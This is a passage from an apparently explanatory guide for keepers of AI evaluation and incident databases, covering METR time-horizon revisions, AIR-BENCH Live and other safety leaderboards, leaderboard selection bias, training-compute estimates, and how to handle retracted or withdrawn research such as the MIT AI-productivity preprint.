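The suite that Kinniment and colleagues used on 20 November extends the range. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites the news site The Information for the main results, which are that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons double roughly every 3.6 months.

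The new suite also includes work that software can't score automatically. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The same models will look less capable on a suite with more of these tasks, so readers need to know each suite's mix of tasks before comparing horizons across suites.

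### How much of the faster growth is real

With a doubling time of d days, horizons grow by a factor of 2^(365/d) in a year. The published figures appear to show a steady acceleration if a reader looks only at the first, second and last rows of this table.

| Version and models | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0, models since 2023 | 165 days | 4.6 times |
| Version 1.1, models since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
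| Version 1.0, models since 2024 | 109 days | 10 times |
| Version 1.1, models since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |
| November 2026 suite | 3.6 months | 10 times |

Almost all the difference between 4.6 and 6.9 comes from the tasks, the software and which models METR reran. AI progress can't explain it, because both figures cover the period since 2023 and mostly the same models. The 6.9 figure also predates the March correction, which lowered the horizons of recent models and raised those of weak ones. That correction alone would make the growth slightly slower.

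The rise from 6.9 to 10 reflects both new models and new tasks. Comparing the November figure with version 1.1's trend since 2023 suggests that progress has sped up, but comparing it with the trend since 2024 suggests that progress has slowed down. To separate the effects of models, tasks and starting dates, an analyst would need results for the same models on both suites and trends over the same dates.

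News reports have already confused the versions. Newsroom America says that the original plot showed horizons doubling every four months, but METR's headline result in March 2025 was about seven months. Four months is close to version 1.1's trend since 2023. Readers who compare 3.6 months with four months instead of seven will see a much smaller change.

None of this means the growth is an illusion. Even the slowest estimate in the table has horizons more than quadrupling every year.

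### What outside checks found

Two reanalyses in late 2026 tested different parts of METR's method. In October, Fithian and Drew Nguyen questioned the assumption that each tenfold increase in the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount.

They used item-response theory, which exam designers developed to estimate question difficulty and student ability together. Here the tasks are the questions and the AI systems are the students. They let the relationship between human time and difficulty follow a spline, a flexible curve made of smoothly joined pieces, instead of a straight line.

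The spline was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. In that range, tasks that take people much longer are hardly any harder for AI. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore a much smaller improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look identical on METR's chart.

To test whether the extra flexibility was worthwhile, they repeatedly left out about a fifth of the task families, fitted the model to the rest and predicted the results for the missing ones. Their approach was more accurate than the standard one on all 12 measures. Most of the improvement came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. Some of the new horizons fell outside METR's 95% confidence intervals.

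The analysis also shows why repeated attempts add less information than their number suggests. When a system attempted the same task repeatedly, it passed every time or failed every time in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the attempts were independent. A system usually either can or can't do a particular task, so eight attempts at one task provide less information than one attempt at each of eight tasks.

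The reanalysis doesn't undermine the exponential trend. The model doesn't use release dates to estimate the horizons, so its assumptions can't create the growth. When the researchers plotted their estimates of each system's general ability on a suitable scale, the result was almost identical to METR's chart. METR's ranking and trend therefore look sound over the range it tested, but the conversion into minutes and hours is less certain. The relationship also may not stay close to a straight line for tasks that take people weeks.

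In November, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examined the human times that METR uses to measure task length. METR treats each task's length as exactly known and ignores attempts in which people failed. Including uncertainty in task lengths widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. Accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

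If every task takes people twice as long as METR thought, every model's horizon doubles, and the ratio between a new model's horizon and an old one's stays the same. An error changes the growth rate only if it affects short and long tasks by different factors. ErnestScribbler points out that METR may have given its harder tasks to more skilled people, which could cause an error of this kind, but the available data can't show whether it did.

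The finding that doubling times are stable applies to errors in human times but not to the choice of tasks. When version 1.1 changed the tasks, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell by a fifth. Correcting for failed human attempts raises horizons, while METR's correction for noise lowers them, so a keeper who made only one of the two corrections might end up further from the truth.

### Comparing scores from two versions

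Scores from two versions of a test are comparable only if the maintainers rerun old models on the new version or if the versions share enough unchanged items to link them. Rerunning is more reliable, but companies withdraw old models, so it isn't always possible.

Suppose model A scores 70% on version 1 of a test and model B scores 70% on version 2. On the 50 items the versions share, A scores 80% and B scores 60%. A is probably the better model, and B probably matched its total because the new items in version 2 are easier. For this comparison, the shared items have to be identical in both versions, and neither model should have seen them in training.

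METR's first two versions can reasonably be linked because 102 of the original 170 tasks were unchanged after the 15 removals and 53 changes. An analyst could use results on those 102 tasks to estimate how a retired model would score on version 1.1, though they include very few of the long tasks.

Automatic updating makes this problem more frequent. *AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade, 2026) presents a safety test that software can extend as governments write new rules. The test measures whether models refuse harmful requests and follows AIR-BENCH 2024, an earlier version that covered 314 specific risks.

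The software first searches 16 sources of policy and legislation, including the websites of the US Congress and the EU's AI Office. A language model picks out clauses that describe a testable harm, and a person reviews them. Other AI agents match each clause to an existing risk or propose a new one. For every risk, a model writes eight harmful requests in the style of randomly chosen characters, and a second model criticises them. The software then creates versions of the requests that appeal to authority, and translates them all into Spanish, Japanese and Portuguese.

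People can check the requests at several points but don't have to. If nobody selects the best five of the eight requests, the software keeps the first five. Skipping the checks makes frequent updates easier, but a badly written request is more likely to get through and affect every model's score.

The first run added 21 risks, including theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), bringing the total to 335. It also rewrote all the old requests. Naphade then tested 14 models on the old and new versions in English, using the same AI judge for both. Scores run from 0 (the model always complied) to 1 (it always refused).

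| Model | AIR-BENCH 2024 | AIR-BENCH Live | Rank in 2024 version | Rank in Live version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 3 | 3 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.81 | 0.62 | 4 | 9 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 5 | 4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.69 | 0.49 | 8 | 12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.64 | 11 | 7 |

Scores were 0.06 lower on average on the new version. When old models have no scores on the new version, a single adjustment to their old scores works only if the new version is harder for every model to the same degree. Subtracting 0.06 from each old score here would leave Kimi K2 in fourth place, when it actually fell to ninth.

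The rewritten requests account for most of the largest drops. DeepSeek V3.2's average fell by 0.20, and the 21 new risks could have lowered it by only about 0.04, even if the model had scored zero on all of them. The comparison still mixes the effects of the rewritten requests and the new risks. Testing the models on only the 314 original risks would separate them.

Filters blocked every request before it reached GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8, so their perfect scores of 1.00 on both versions measure the filters. If either company relaxed its filter, its score could fall sharply without any change to the model, so the leaderboard should list the system tested, including any filter, alongside each score.

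Other safety leaderboards, such as AILuminate from the industry consortium MLCommons, have a similar problem. AILuminate grades a system partly by comparing its rate of unsafe responses with that of reference models. A system with less than half the reference rate gets "very good", and one with between half and one and a half times the rate gets "good". If the reference rate is 2%, a system that gives unsafe responses 0.8% of the time gets "very good". If MLCommons later chose safer reference models with a rate of 1%, the same system would get only "good". Adding a language, as version 1.1 did with French in February 2025, is easier to handle as long as each language keeps its own grade.

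HELM Safety, from Stanford University, averages the results of several existing safety tests. Adding a test to such an average changes every model's overall score. For example, a model that averages 0.95 on five tests and scores 0.65 on a sixth drops to 0.90. If the maintainers also publish the results for each test, readers can still calculate the original five-test average for new models and compare them with earlier ones.

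### Picking the best of many attempts

A score can also be too high because the company submitted several versions of a model and published only the best result. The highest score is probably partly due to luck, as with the choice of instructions in MIT's pilot.

Suppose a company tests 10 equally good variants, and the errors in their scores are independent and normally distributed. The highest score will average about 1.5 standard deviations of that error above the variants' true level. If the standard deviation is 10 rating points, the company gains about 15 points on average without improving anything. The expected gain is about 6 points with two variants and about 20 with 27.

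The last number comes from a real case. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied Arena, a leaderboard that ranks models by people's votes between pairs of anonymous answers, and found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants before it released Llama 4. Those variants probably differed in quality, so some of the best one's advantage may have been real. The calculation gives only the part that comes from luck.

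Arena replied that all companies could submit models for testing, and that it wasn't unfair to the others if one company chose to submit more. This is a reasonable answer to the fairness complaint, but it doesn't solve the statistical problem. If every company tested 27 variants and published the best score, the ranking might be fair, but all the scores would still be too high. In practice, small research groups can't afford to test as many variants as Meta can.

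The most effective remedy is to choose the variant with one set of votes and score it with a fresh set, because the luck that helped it win the first round won't carry over. Collecting more votes also helps, but halving the noise takes four times as many. If a leaderboard's operators can't collect a second set, they could at least publish how many variants each company tested, so that readers can judge how large the bias might be.

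The same bias can affect tests that companies run themselves. A developer can run a public safety test such as AIR-BENCH Live on many versions of a model and publish one result. Because the versions answer the same questions, their scores share some of the same chance error, which reduces the bias. But the developer may still be choosing the version that happens to suit those particular questions.

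### When a company discloses a fact

Some entries begin as estimates because the true value is secret. An important example is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Developers of the largest models rarely publish it, so outsiders estimate it from other information.

Someone who knows the size of a model and its training data can estimate the number of operations used in training by multiplying the model's parameters (its adjustable values) by the number of tokens (pieces of text) it trained on, and then by six. Otherwise, they can estimate it from the hardware and how long it ran. For example, 20,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second, running for 90 days at 40% of their maximum speed, perform about 6 × 10^25 operations. Wrongly assuming 180 days would double the estimate to about 1.2 × 10^26.

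An error of that size can matter legally. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and one of the two estimates is above that threshold while the other is below it.

Epoch AI, which keeps a large public database of AI models, labels its compute estimates by how certain they are. It expects a "confident" estimate to be right within a factor of 3, a "likely" one within a factor of 10 and a "speculative" one within a factor of about 30. A "likely" estimate of 2 × 10^26 therefore has a range of 2 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^27, which is too wide to show whether a model is above California's threshold. Epoch AI also keeps notes on how it reached an estimate, so its staff can see which assumption to change when a new fact comes out.

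In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that public estimates of Claude models' training compute had typically been too high. He wrote that Anthropic had used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026.

A keeper can't use a statement about "most" models to correct any single entry. But it shows that the errors tend to go in the same direction, which readers can't tell from the label "within a factor of 10". The keeper should look for an assumption that these errors share, such as that a more capable model must have needed a larger training run, and review every entry that relies on it, including those for other companies.

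When a company publishes an exact figure for a model, the database's keeper should replace the estimate, mark the new value as disclosed and keep the old estimate on record. The keeper can then compare old estimates with disclosed values to learn how accurate the estimation method is. If the disclosed values fall outside the stated ranges much more often than the labels imply, the keeper should widen the ranges for the remaining estimates.

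Disclosed figures need some caution too. A company may have reason to report a low number if a law applies only above a threshold, and companies can count differently, for instance by excluding failed runs or the computation used to generate training data. The entry should record who supplied the figure and what it includes.

Correcting the estimate of a model's compute also changes estimates of algorithmic progress. Researchers often measure this progress by how much less computation a new model needs to match an older one. If they thought a model used 3 × 10^26 operations and it actually used 10^26, it was three times as efficient as they believed. Its test scores stay the same, but part of the improvement they had attributed to computing power must have come from better methods.

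## Handling retracted, withdrawn and discredited work

An entry usually remains usable after a correction. But sometimes people should stop relying on the underlying work altogether, for example because its data are unreliable or its main argument has a fatal error. The database's maintainers then have to find out about the problem, work out which of their figures depend on the work, and decide what to do with the entry.

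### What the different notices mean

People often use "retracted" for any kind of bad news about a paper, but several different things can happen to one.

| Event | Who is responsible | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | The journal or the author | Part of the work was wrong, and the rest stands |
| Expression of concern | The journal or preprint server | The work may be unreliable, and an investigation may still be going on |
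| Retraction | Usually a journal, sometimes an author or institution | Nobody should rely on the work |
| Preprint withdrawal | Usually the author | The author no longer offers the paper, for reasons that range from a fatal error to a merger with another paper |
| Failed replication | Other researchers | A repeat of the study gave a different result, and either study could be wrong |

A single set of bad data can discredit several papers. O'Mathúna (2022), in *Ivermectin and the Integrity of Healthcare Evidence During COVID-19*, describes the case of Surgisphere, an American company that claimed to hold the health records of Covid patients from hospitals around the world. In May 2020 *The Lancet* published an article that used data on almost 100,000 of these patients and reported more deaths among those who took hydroxychloroquine. The next day, the World Health Organization halted the drug's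 use in a large international trial.

Readers then noticed that the data included more Australian patients than Australia had diagnosed, and *The Lancet* published a correction. Surgisphere refused to let anyone check the data independently. Every co-author except the company's owner retracted the article, along with another in *The New England Journal of Medicine*. Some of the co-authors also withdrew a preprint about ivermectin, a drug for parasitic worms, saying only that it wasn't ready for peer review.

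A database maintainer who stopped checking the *Lancet* article after its correction would have treated it as fixed. Checking only for journal retractions would also have missed the preprint, even though it used data from the same company.

### Why AI safety work often gets no notice

Journals initiate most retractions. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*, examined 1,330 retracted clinical trials and found that journals had initiated 85% of the retractions and authors 9%.

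A lot of AI safety work appears in preprints, blog posts and company reports rather than journals, so no editor is responsible for investigating complaints. Bloggers can rewrite or delete their posts, and companies can put a new PDF at the same address. Some organisations voluntarily publish corrections, as METR did when it found the mistake in its formula. A failed replication is even easier to miss, because it is a separate paper and the original study's page usually stays the same.

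arXiv has the most formal system of the places where AI safety researchers usually publish. According to its help page *Withdrawing an article*, nobody can completely remove a paper once arXiv has announced it. The new version that a withdrawal creates shows who withdrew the paper and why, and has no link to download the text. The earlier versions keep their full text, under a banner that tells readers about the withdrawal.

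A reader who has saved a direct link to the PDF of version 1 may never see the banner. The biology and medicine servers bioRxiv and medRxiv handle this better. According to bioRxiv's *Preprint withdrawals* (2023), they put a "Withdrawn" watermark on the PDFs of all earlier versions, and since August 2023 they have also added the word to the start of the title sent to search engines and indexes. If a journal retracts an article, SSRN, a server popular with economists and lawyers, can instead withdraw the matching preprint, remove its PDF and abstract, and leave a notice that links to the journal's (*SSRN Retraction and Removal Policy*).

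### What an arXiv withdrawal tells a keeper

A withdrawn preprint isn't necessarily wrong. Rao, Young and colleagues (2024) collected more than 14,000 papers withdrawn from arXiv up to September 2024 and used GPT-4 to sort the authors' comments by reason. The most common reason was a factual, methodological or other critical error (6,018 papers, about 40%). Another 3,143 papers were incomplete, 2,843 had become part of another publication, and only 136 were withdrawn for plagiarism.

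A program that marked every withdrawn paper as discredited would mislabel thousands. If an author withdrew a paper because it was merged into a longer one, for instance, the database's maintainer should link the entry to the longer paper and keep the finding.

The comments don't always make the reason for withdrawal clear. *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs* (2025), which used the same collection to test whether language models can find errors, gives the example "This paper has been withdrawn due to some mistakes". It also found that many comments used identical wording about a sign error in equation 1, apparently from a template that arXiv once provided. When a comment is this vague, the keeper can email the author or record the reason as unknown.

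Rao and colleagues report a withdrawal rate of 1.3% in arXiv's machine learning category and 8.0% in differential geometry. The lower rate doesn't show that machine learning papers are more reliable. An error in a proof can force an author to give up the whole result, while a researcher who runs an experiment badly may never learn about the problem or may leave the paper up. At 1.3%, about 13 of every 1,000 machine learning preprints in a database would be withdrawn, and perhaps five of those would have critical errors.

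### A procedure for keepers

1. **Detect the problem.** The keepers match the DOI and title of each source against the Retraction Watch Database, which covers journals and is now part of Crossref, a registry of DOIs. It had over 59,000 retractions according to Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* of 17 May 2025. For preprints, they open the newest version of each arXiv page and look for a withdrawal.
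2. **Mark the entry without deleting it.** The mark gives the type of notice, who issued it, the date, the reason and a link.
3. **List every figure that depends on the entry.** These include totals, averages, charts and written conclusions, as well as figures in databases that copy the entry, such as MIT's Incident Tracker.
4. **Recompute those figures** without the entry, and keep the old values.
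5. **Tell users.** The keepers put a notice next to each figure that changed, and write to subscribers and to the authors of any reports they know have quoted it.
6. **Log the change** like any other correction.

The first step is more work than it sounds. arXiv's withdrawals are public, but Rao and colleagues needed arXiv's help to compile a full list. Their dataset can't replace regular checks because it ends in September 2024, omits papers withdrawn for personal reasons, and allows authors to request the removal of their papers. A keeper can more easily write a program that checks the arXiv page of every paper in the database. Asking a chatbot is a poor shortcut, since Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* of 22 November 2025 links to a study that found AI unreliable at identifying retracted papers.

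The third step depends on earlier record-keeping. If a program calculates all the totals and charts from the entries, rerunning it updates them. Sentences are harder to update, because someone may have written "most studies find an effect" two years ago on a page that no program reads. The list of published claims that keepers check after other changes will help them find such sentences if it also records which entries support each claim.

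### An example with three studies

Suppose a living review combines three studies of whether a training method makes AI models refuse harmful requests more often. A positive effect means the method works. The studies are usually combined by weighting each one by the inverse of its variance (1 divided by the square of its standard error), so more precise studies count for more.

| Study | Effect | Standard error | Weight | Effect × weight |
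|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.10 | 100 | 10 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.10 | 100 | 5 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.15 | 44.4 | 26.7 |
| Total | | | 244.4 | 41.7 |

The pooled effect is 41.7 / 244.4, or about 0.17, and its standard error is 1 / √244.4, or about 0.064. Dividing the effect by its standard error gives a z-score of about 2.7. This is above 1.96, the conventional threshold for statistical significance, so the review reports that the method works.

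Study C is then withdrawn because of a bug in its scoring program. Without it, the pooled effect is 15 / 200, or 0.075, with a standard error of about 0.071 and a z-score of about 1.1, so the result is no longer statistically significant. Study C had only 18% of the weight, but it supplied 64% of the total in the last column because its effect was so large.

The new result's 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.06 to 0.21, so the method could still have a modest benefit. The review's conclusion should change from "the method works" to "the evidence is unclear".

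The keepers could have known in advance that the finding depended on study C. Leaving out only study A would have given a z of 2.6, and leaving out only study B would have given 3.1. Repeating the calculation with each study left out in turn takes a program almost no time and shows the keepers which papers they most need to watch.

The calculation above assumes that all three studies measure the same true effect, which is doubtful when one result is so far from the others. A common random-effects model, which allows the true effect to differ between studies, gives a larger pooled effect of 0.23 but a z-score of only 1.5. A review that used this model would not have reported a significant finding, so it would have had less to correct.

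### How much retracted trials change medical reviews

The VITALITY study, by Xu and colleagues, is the largest test of how retracted trials affect meta-analyses in practice. The researchers took retracted trials from the Retraction Watch Database and followed later citations to find 847 systematic reviews that had included the trials in a meta-analysis. They were able to reproduce the published results of 3,902 meta-analyses from the reported data, then recalculate each one without the retracted trials.

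| What changed after removing the retracted trials | Share of meta-analyses |
|---|---|
| Statistical significance | 16.0% |
| Direction of the effect | 8.4% |
| Both significance and direction | 3.9% |
| Size of the effect, by more than half | 15.7% |

All of these meta-analyses contained at least one retracted trial, so the percentages don't apply to medical reviews in general. The table also overstates how much of the change comes from bad data, because dropping any trial from a small meta-analysis can change the result. Still, anyone maintaining a review that includes a retracted trial has to drop that trial, and in about one case in six the main result will gain or lose statistical significance.

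The odds of a change in direction were 2.6 times as high for meta-analyses with 10 studies as for those with 20 or more. This matters for AI safety, where a new question may have only a handful of comparable studies.

Removing a retracted study can also make a nonsignificant result significant. One meta-analysis compared how many mature egg follicles two fertility drugs produced. With all four trials, the difference was −0.40 and far from significant, but without the retracted trial it was 0.20 and clearly significant. Database keepers therefore can't assume that a retraction matters only when it could overturn a positive result.

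Other studies have found smaller effects. A 2025 study of 50 reviews in leading medical journals, described by the French research centre CRESS, recalculated 166 meta-analyses. Significance changed in 18 of them, or about one in nine, according to the medical reference site GPnotebook. *Effect of Alerting Authors of Systematic Reviews and Guidelines*, by Avenell, Bolland and colleagues, cites an earlier study of 50 meta-analyses that found little influence and suggested that it depends on the context. The rate probably varies with the size of the reviews and the number of retracted trials in each.

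The timing of retractions is at least as important as their size. In the CRESS study, 74% of the reviews came out before the retraction, so their authors couldn't have known about it. The figure was about 62% in the VITALITY study, where the median time from a trial's publication to its retraction was 21 months. A database that checks a paper only when it creates the entry will miss most later retractions. Even careful teams have to keep checking. Xu and colleagues found Cochrane reviews that had removed retracted trials in an update and later had more of their included trials retracted.

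Of the VITALITY reviews, 38% appeared after at least one of their trials had been retracted, so a simple search would have caught the problem. Most of the affected reviews were never corrected.

Some of the errors may have spread to clinical guidelines. Xu and colleagues identified 68 reviews with substantially distorted results and 157 guidelines that used evidence from those reviews. 157 is an upper limit on the number of these guidelines affected, because a guideline can cite a review without using the distorted part. In one of their examples, a guideline on nausea after surgery cited a review in which the result for one drug comparison had changed, but didn't use that result. To find out whether a retraction matters to a report, someone has to read the sentence that contains the citation.

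### Ivermectin and the checks that followed

During the pandemic, several reviews reported that ivermectin helped Covid patients. In *Ivermectin for the prevention of COVID-19*, Hill, Mirchandani and colleagues (2022) cite their earlier reanalysis of these treatment trials, which suggested that the significant benefit came from studies that were potentially fraudulent or had a high risk of bias.

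One of the studies that worried them was an Egyptian preprint that covered both treatment and prevention. The preprint server Research Square took it down on 15 July 2021 because of "ethical concerns". By then people had reported that about 79 participants appeared to be duplicates, that some deaths were dated before the trial began, and that parts of the text were plagiarised.

Hill and colleagues then looked at prevention. In the Egyptian preprint, 2% of people who took ivermectin caught Covid, compared with 10% of the others. Hill and colleagues combined this preprint with two other trials and found no significant benefit (P = 0.17). They still found no significant benefit without the preprint (P = 0.39), so in this case its withdrawal did not change the conclusion.

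Two trials together showed no significant benefit from ivermectin in preventing infections with symptoms (P = 0.07). When Hill and colleagues excluded one because of its high risk of bias, only a trial from Singapore remained, and the benefit became significant (P = 0.003). They didn't recommend the drug on that basis. The Singapore result came from an analysis chosen after the trial, and in the same trial ivermectin did worse than the other treatments at preventing laboratory-confirmed infections. A keeper who removes weak studies by a fixed rule, without checking those that remain, could give one odd result too much weight.

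The affair changed what some reviewers check. The standard tool for judging a trial's risk of bias relies mainly on what the authors report about their methods, so it can miss invented patients. Hill and colleagues added several tests of the data:

- whether the groups were similar at the start of the trial
- whether patients joined each group on similar dates
- whether each hospital recruited evenly for all the groups
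- whether the patient records, where available, contained duplicates or were suspiciously alike

Other reviewers became stricter. *Comparison of Trials Using Ivermectin for COVID-19 Between Regions*, a later meta-analysis of 12 trials, excluded any study under scrutiny for fraud and included an extra analysis of only the properly randomised trials. Formal tools can also help, and O'Mathúna mentions one designed specifically to detect fraud.

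Maintainers of AI safety databases could run similar checks. They could ask for the full transcripts behind a study of model behaviour, then look for duplicated conversations or tests dated before the model's release. This is too much work for every entry, but it would be reasonable for the few studies that a headline figure depends on.

### The MIT preprint on AI and scientific discovery

The clearest recent AI case started in November 2024, when an economics PhD student at MIT posted *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* on arXiv. The paper described an AI tool at a company with over 1,000 researchers. Teams that used it supposedly discovered 44% more materials, according to The Decoder's *MIT says a high-profile AI productivity study used data that cannot be trusted*. The result mattered for forecasts of how much AI will speed up science, and the paper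 spread quickly. Those that cited it include *The Economist*, *The Wall Street Journal*, the European Central Bank and the US Congressional Research Service, according to Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct*.

Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, two MIT professors thanked in a footnote to the paper, became concerned about the research and reported it to the university. MIT began a confidential review in early February 2025. On 16 May it announced in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". Readers had no formal warning during the roughly three months of the investigation.

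MIT understood that only authors could request a withdrawal from arXiv. It had directed the author to request one, but the author had not, so MIT asked arXiv to mark the paper as withdrawn. A program that checked arXiv for withdrawals that morning would not have flagged the paper. No journal could retract it, because none had published it.

News of MIT's statement also spread informally, for example through an Effective Altruism Forum post titled *A widely shared AI productivity paper was retracted*. The statement fits a broad definition of retraction, since an institution formally told readers not to rely on the work. But a reader who saw the post's title and looked for a journal's retraction notice wouldn't find one, and might wrongly conclude that the paper was reliable.

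A careful maintainer would have marked the entry "disavowed by the author's university, 16 May 2025", linked to the statement, and removed the 44% figure from any average or forecast. The label shouldn't describe the data as fabricated, because MIT did not make that accusation. MIT said that student privacy laws and its own policy prevented it from disclosing the outcome of its review.

The other documents that cited the paper are harder to fix than a database entry. Readers of a central bank's report would see no warning unless the bank added one. So before anything goes wrong, keepers should record, as far as they can, who has quoted their figures.

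### When later reporting contradicts an incident

Incident databases have a related problem with news reports. Suppose an article cites a laboratory's analysis to claim that a damaging video of a politician is a deepfake, and the AI Incident Database adds the incident. A month later, the analysis turns out to be forged. The video may be genuine, or someone may have faked it without AI.

In their editing guide, Atherton and McGregor tell editors to pause adding new material or revise the record to reflect the uncertainty when later reporting undermines a core premise of an incident. Editors shouldn't keep a confident claim about AI just because an earlier source made it. If they can no longer support the claim that AI was involved, they may have to reclassify the record or remove it from the incident collection.

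This is a fairly low bar for removal, because nobody has to prove that the video is genuine. It makes sense for this database, because an incident without a source for its essential facts would no longer qualify for inclusion. But the database will also lose some real AI incidents because the evidence for them was poor.

The rule doesn't specify what should appear at the address of a removed incident. A short page with the old title, the date of removal and the reason would be enough. Without one, someone who follows a citation from an old report could suspect that the politician's lawyers had the record taken down.

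### Marking or deleting

The main argument for deletion is that people ignore labels. An analyst who downloads the whole database may count retracted entries without checking the column that marks retractions, and deleting those entries prevents this mistake.

Deleting a discredited paper's entry causes problems that marking the entry would avoid. Readers who have an old figure can't find out why it changed, and links from earlier reports stop working. An automated search may also find the paper again and add it as a new entry, because the database no longer has a record that its maintainers rejected it.

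Maintainers can leave entries marked as retracted, withdrawn or discredited out of the standard download and all totals, and offer a second file that includes them. Most users will then get the right counts by default, even if they don't check for marked entries, and anyone who wants to study the discredited work can use the second file.

Some material must be removed, for example if it identifies a private victim or a court orders its removal. Rao and colleagues faced a milder problem. One author had explained a withdrawal with the words "I am ashamed to have written this paper". Such comments are already public, but a searchable collection makes them much easier to find. A database can usually remove the sensitive text and keep the identifier, the date and a general reason.

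### Work that is still in dispute

Keepers who wait for a formal notice will often wait a long time. Retractions can take years and make up only a small part of flawed research, according to *Beyond retractions*, an opinion article in *The BMJ*. But a keeper who acts on the first accusation may discredit a sound study. A replication can fail because the second team made a mistake or tested a newer version of the model. Companies and rival researchers may also have a motive to attack a result.

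A database keeper who publishes an accusation may also be sued long before any official body confirms it. Retraction Watch's list for the week of 22 November 2025 includes a computing society that pulled works for "citation falsification" months after a court convicted a research misconduct sleuth of defamation.

An intermediate status, such as "disputed", helps because it lets the keeper report what other people have said without adding a verdict. "Two teams report that they could not reproduce this result" is safer than "unreliable", and more useful, since readers can look at the two attempts. The author should be able to add a reply to the entry.

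While a study has this status, the keepers can publish the result both with and without it. In the example above, they would report a pooled effect of 0.17 with study C and 0.075 without it, and explain that the conclusion depends on a disputed paper. Publishing a single number would be more convenient but would hide the dispute.

A "disputed" label can do lasting harm if nobody removes it. SSRN's expressions of concern are explicitly temporary. When the journal finishes its investigation, SSRN either removes the notice or acts on the outcome. Most AI safety work has no journal to investigate it, so the keepers have to set a date themselves, perhaps six months ahead, to review the evidence again and either lift the label, keep it for a stated reason, or mark the work as discredited.

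## Citing a figure that will change

Few people read a database's changelog. Most see its figures in a report or a headline, which stays the same when the database changes. For example, Stanford University's AI Index, an annual report on the state of AI, publishes totals from the AI Incident Database each year, and journalists then quote the Index.

### From the database to the headline

In *Responsible AI*, a chapter of the 2025 Index, Reuel (2025) cited 233 reported incidents for 2024, 56.4% more than in 2023. Reuel thought the rise probably reflected both wider use of AI and greater public awareness, and said the real number was likely higher because many incidents go unreported.

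Summaries of the finding soon dropped these qualifications. Stanford HAI (2025), the institute that publishes the Index, summarised it under the heading "A Jump in Problematic AI" and left out the word "reported". The headline of Tom's Hardware's *AI costs drop 280-fold, but harmful incidents rise 56% in last year* credits Stanford's report but not the database. Someone who reads only the headline can't tell which year the 56% covers, or that it refers to events editors found in public reports.

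The unit is also easy to get wrong. Reuel put the finding under a heading about "AI incident reports", but the 233 are incidents, and one incident can have many reports. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) counted 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports in the database on 13 October 2025, so confusing the two can make a total wrong by a factor of more than four.

### Two totals for 2023

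If 233 incidents is 56.4% more than the 2023 total, that total was 149. A year earlier, Reuel (2024) had reported it as 123 in *Responsible AI*. The 2023 total grew by 26 incidents, or 21%, after Stanford first published it.

Neither figure is a mistake. Editors keep finding old events and adding them under the dates they happened. Our World in Data warns in the notes to its chart of the same data, *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025), that the numbers for past years may change. Reuel's 2025 chapter has a similar footnote.

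A writer who misses the warning might take 123 from the older report and 233 from the newer one, and claim a rise of 89% instead of 56%. Both numbers were in the database, but at different times.

| AI Index edition | Latest year | Year before | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 123 (for 2023) | 93 (for 2022) | 32.3% |
| 2025 | 233 (for 2024) | 149 (for 2023) | 56.4% |
| 2026 | 362 (for 2025) | 233 (for 2024) | 55.4% |

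The figures 93 and 149 were calculated from the published percentages, and 55.4% from the two totals in Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026).

The last row looks odd. The total for 2023 grew by 21% in a year, but the total for 2024 apparently didn't grow at all. Stanford may have copied the 233 from its previous edition instead of counting again. If the 2024 total had also grown by 21%, it would have been about 282, and the rise to 362 would have been 28% instead of 55%.

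If the 233 is an old figure, growth only appears steady at 56.4% and 55.4% because the two percentages are calculated differently. The first compares two years within one snapshot, and the second compares totals from two snapshots. With first-published totals throughout (123, 233 and 362), growth slowed from 89% to 55%. With single snapshots, it slowed from 56% to perhaps 28%.

Someone quoting the Index should therefore take the figures for both years from the same snapshot. Both figures will then be based on the same records and rules, and a reader can check the calculation against one source.

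Figures from before the 2024 edition need even more care. Stanford HAI's *Technical AI Ethics* (2023) reported that incidents and controversies had increased 26-fold since 2012, but it used AIAAIC, a different database. Joining that figure to the later series would mix two sets of inclusion rules.

### Why the latest year looks too small

Taking both years' counts from one snapshot introduces an error in the other direction, because editors have had less time to find incidents from the latest year. Suppose 200 incidents happen every year, and editors have recorded 80% of a year's incidents by the following spring and 97% a year after that. Each spring's snapshot will show 160 incidents for the latest year and 194 for the year before, so incidents will seem to have fallen by 18%.

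The delays in the real database are long enough to affect a published count. Atherton listed the 148 incidents that editors added between May and July 2026. Of these, four have no date and 53 have dates before 2026, including 41 from 2025 and an alleged wrongful arrest in Maryland from June 2021. Stanford published its count of 362 incidents for 2025 in April. Adding the 41 would bring that count to about 403 by the end of July, assuming editors didn't remove or redate any incidents.

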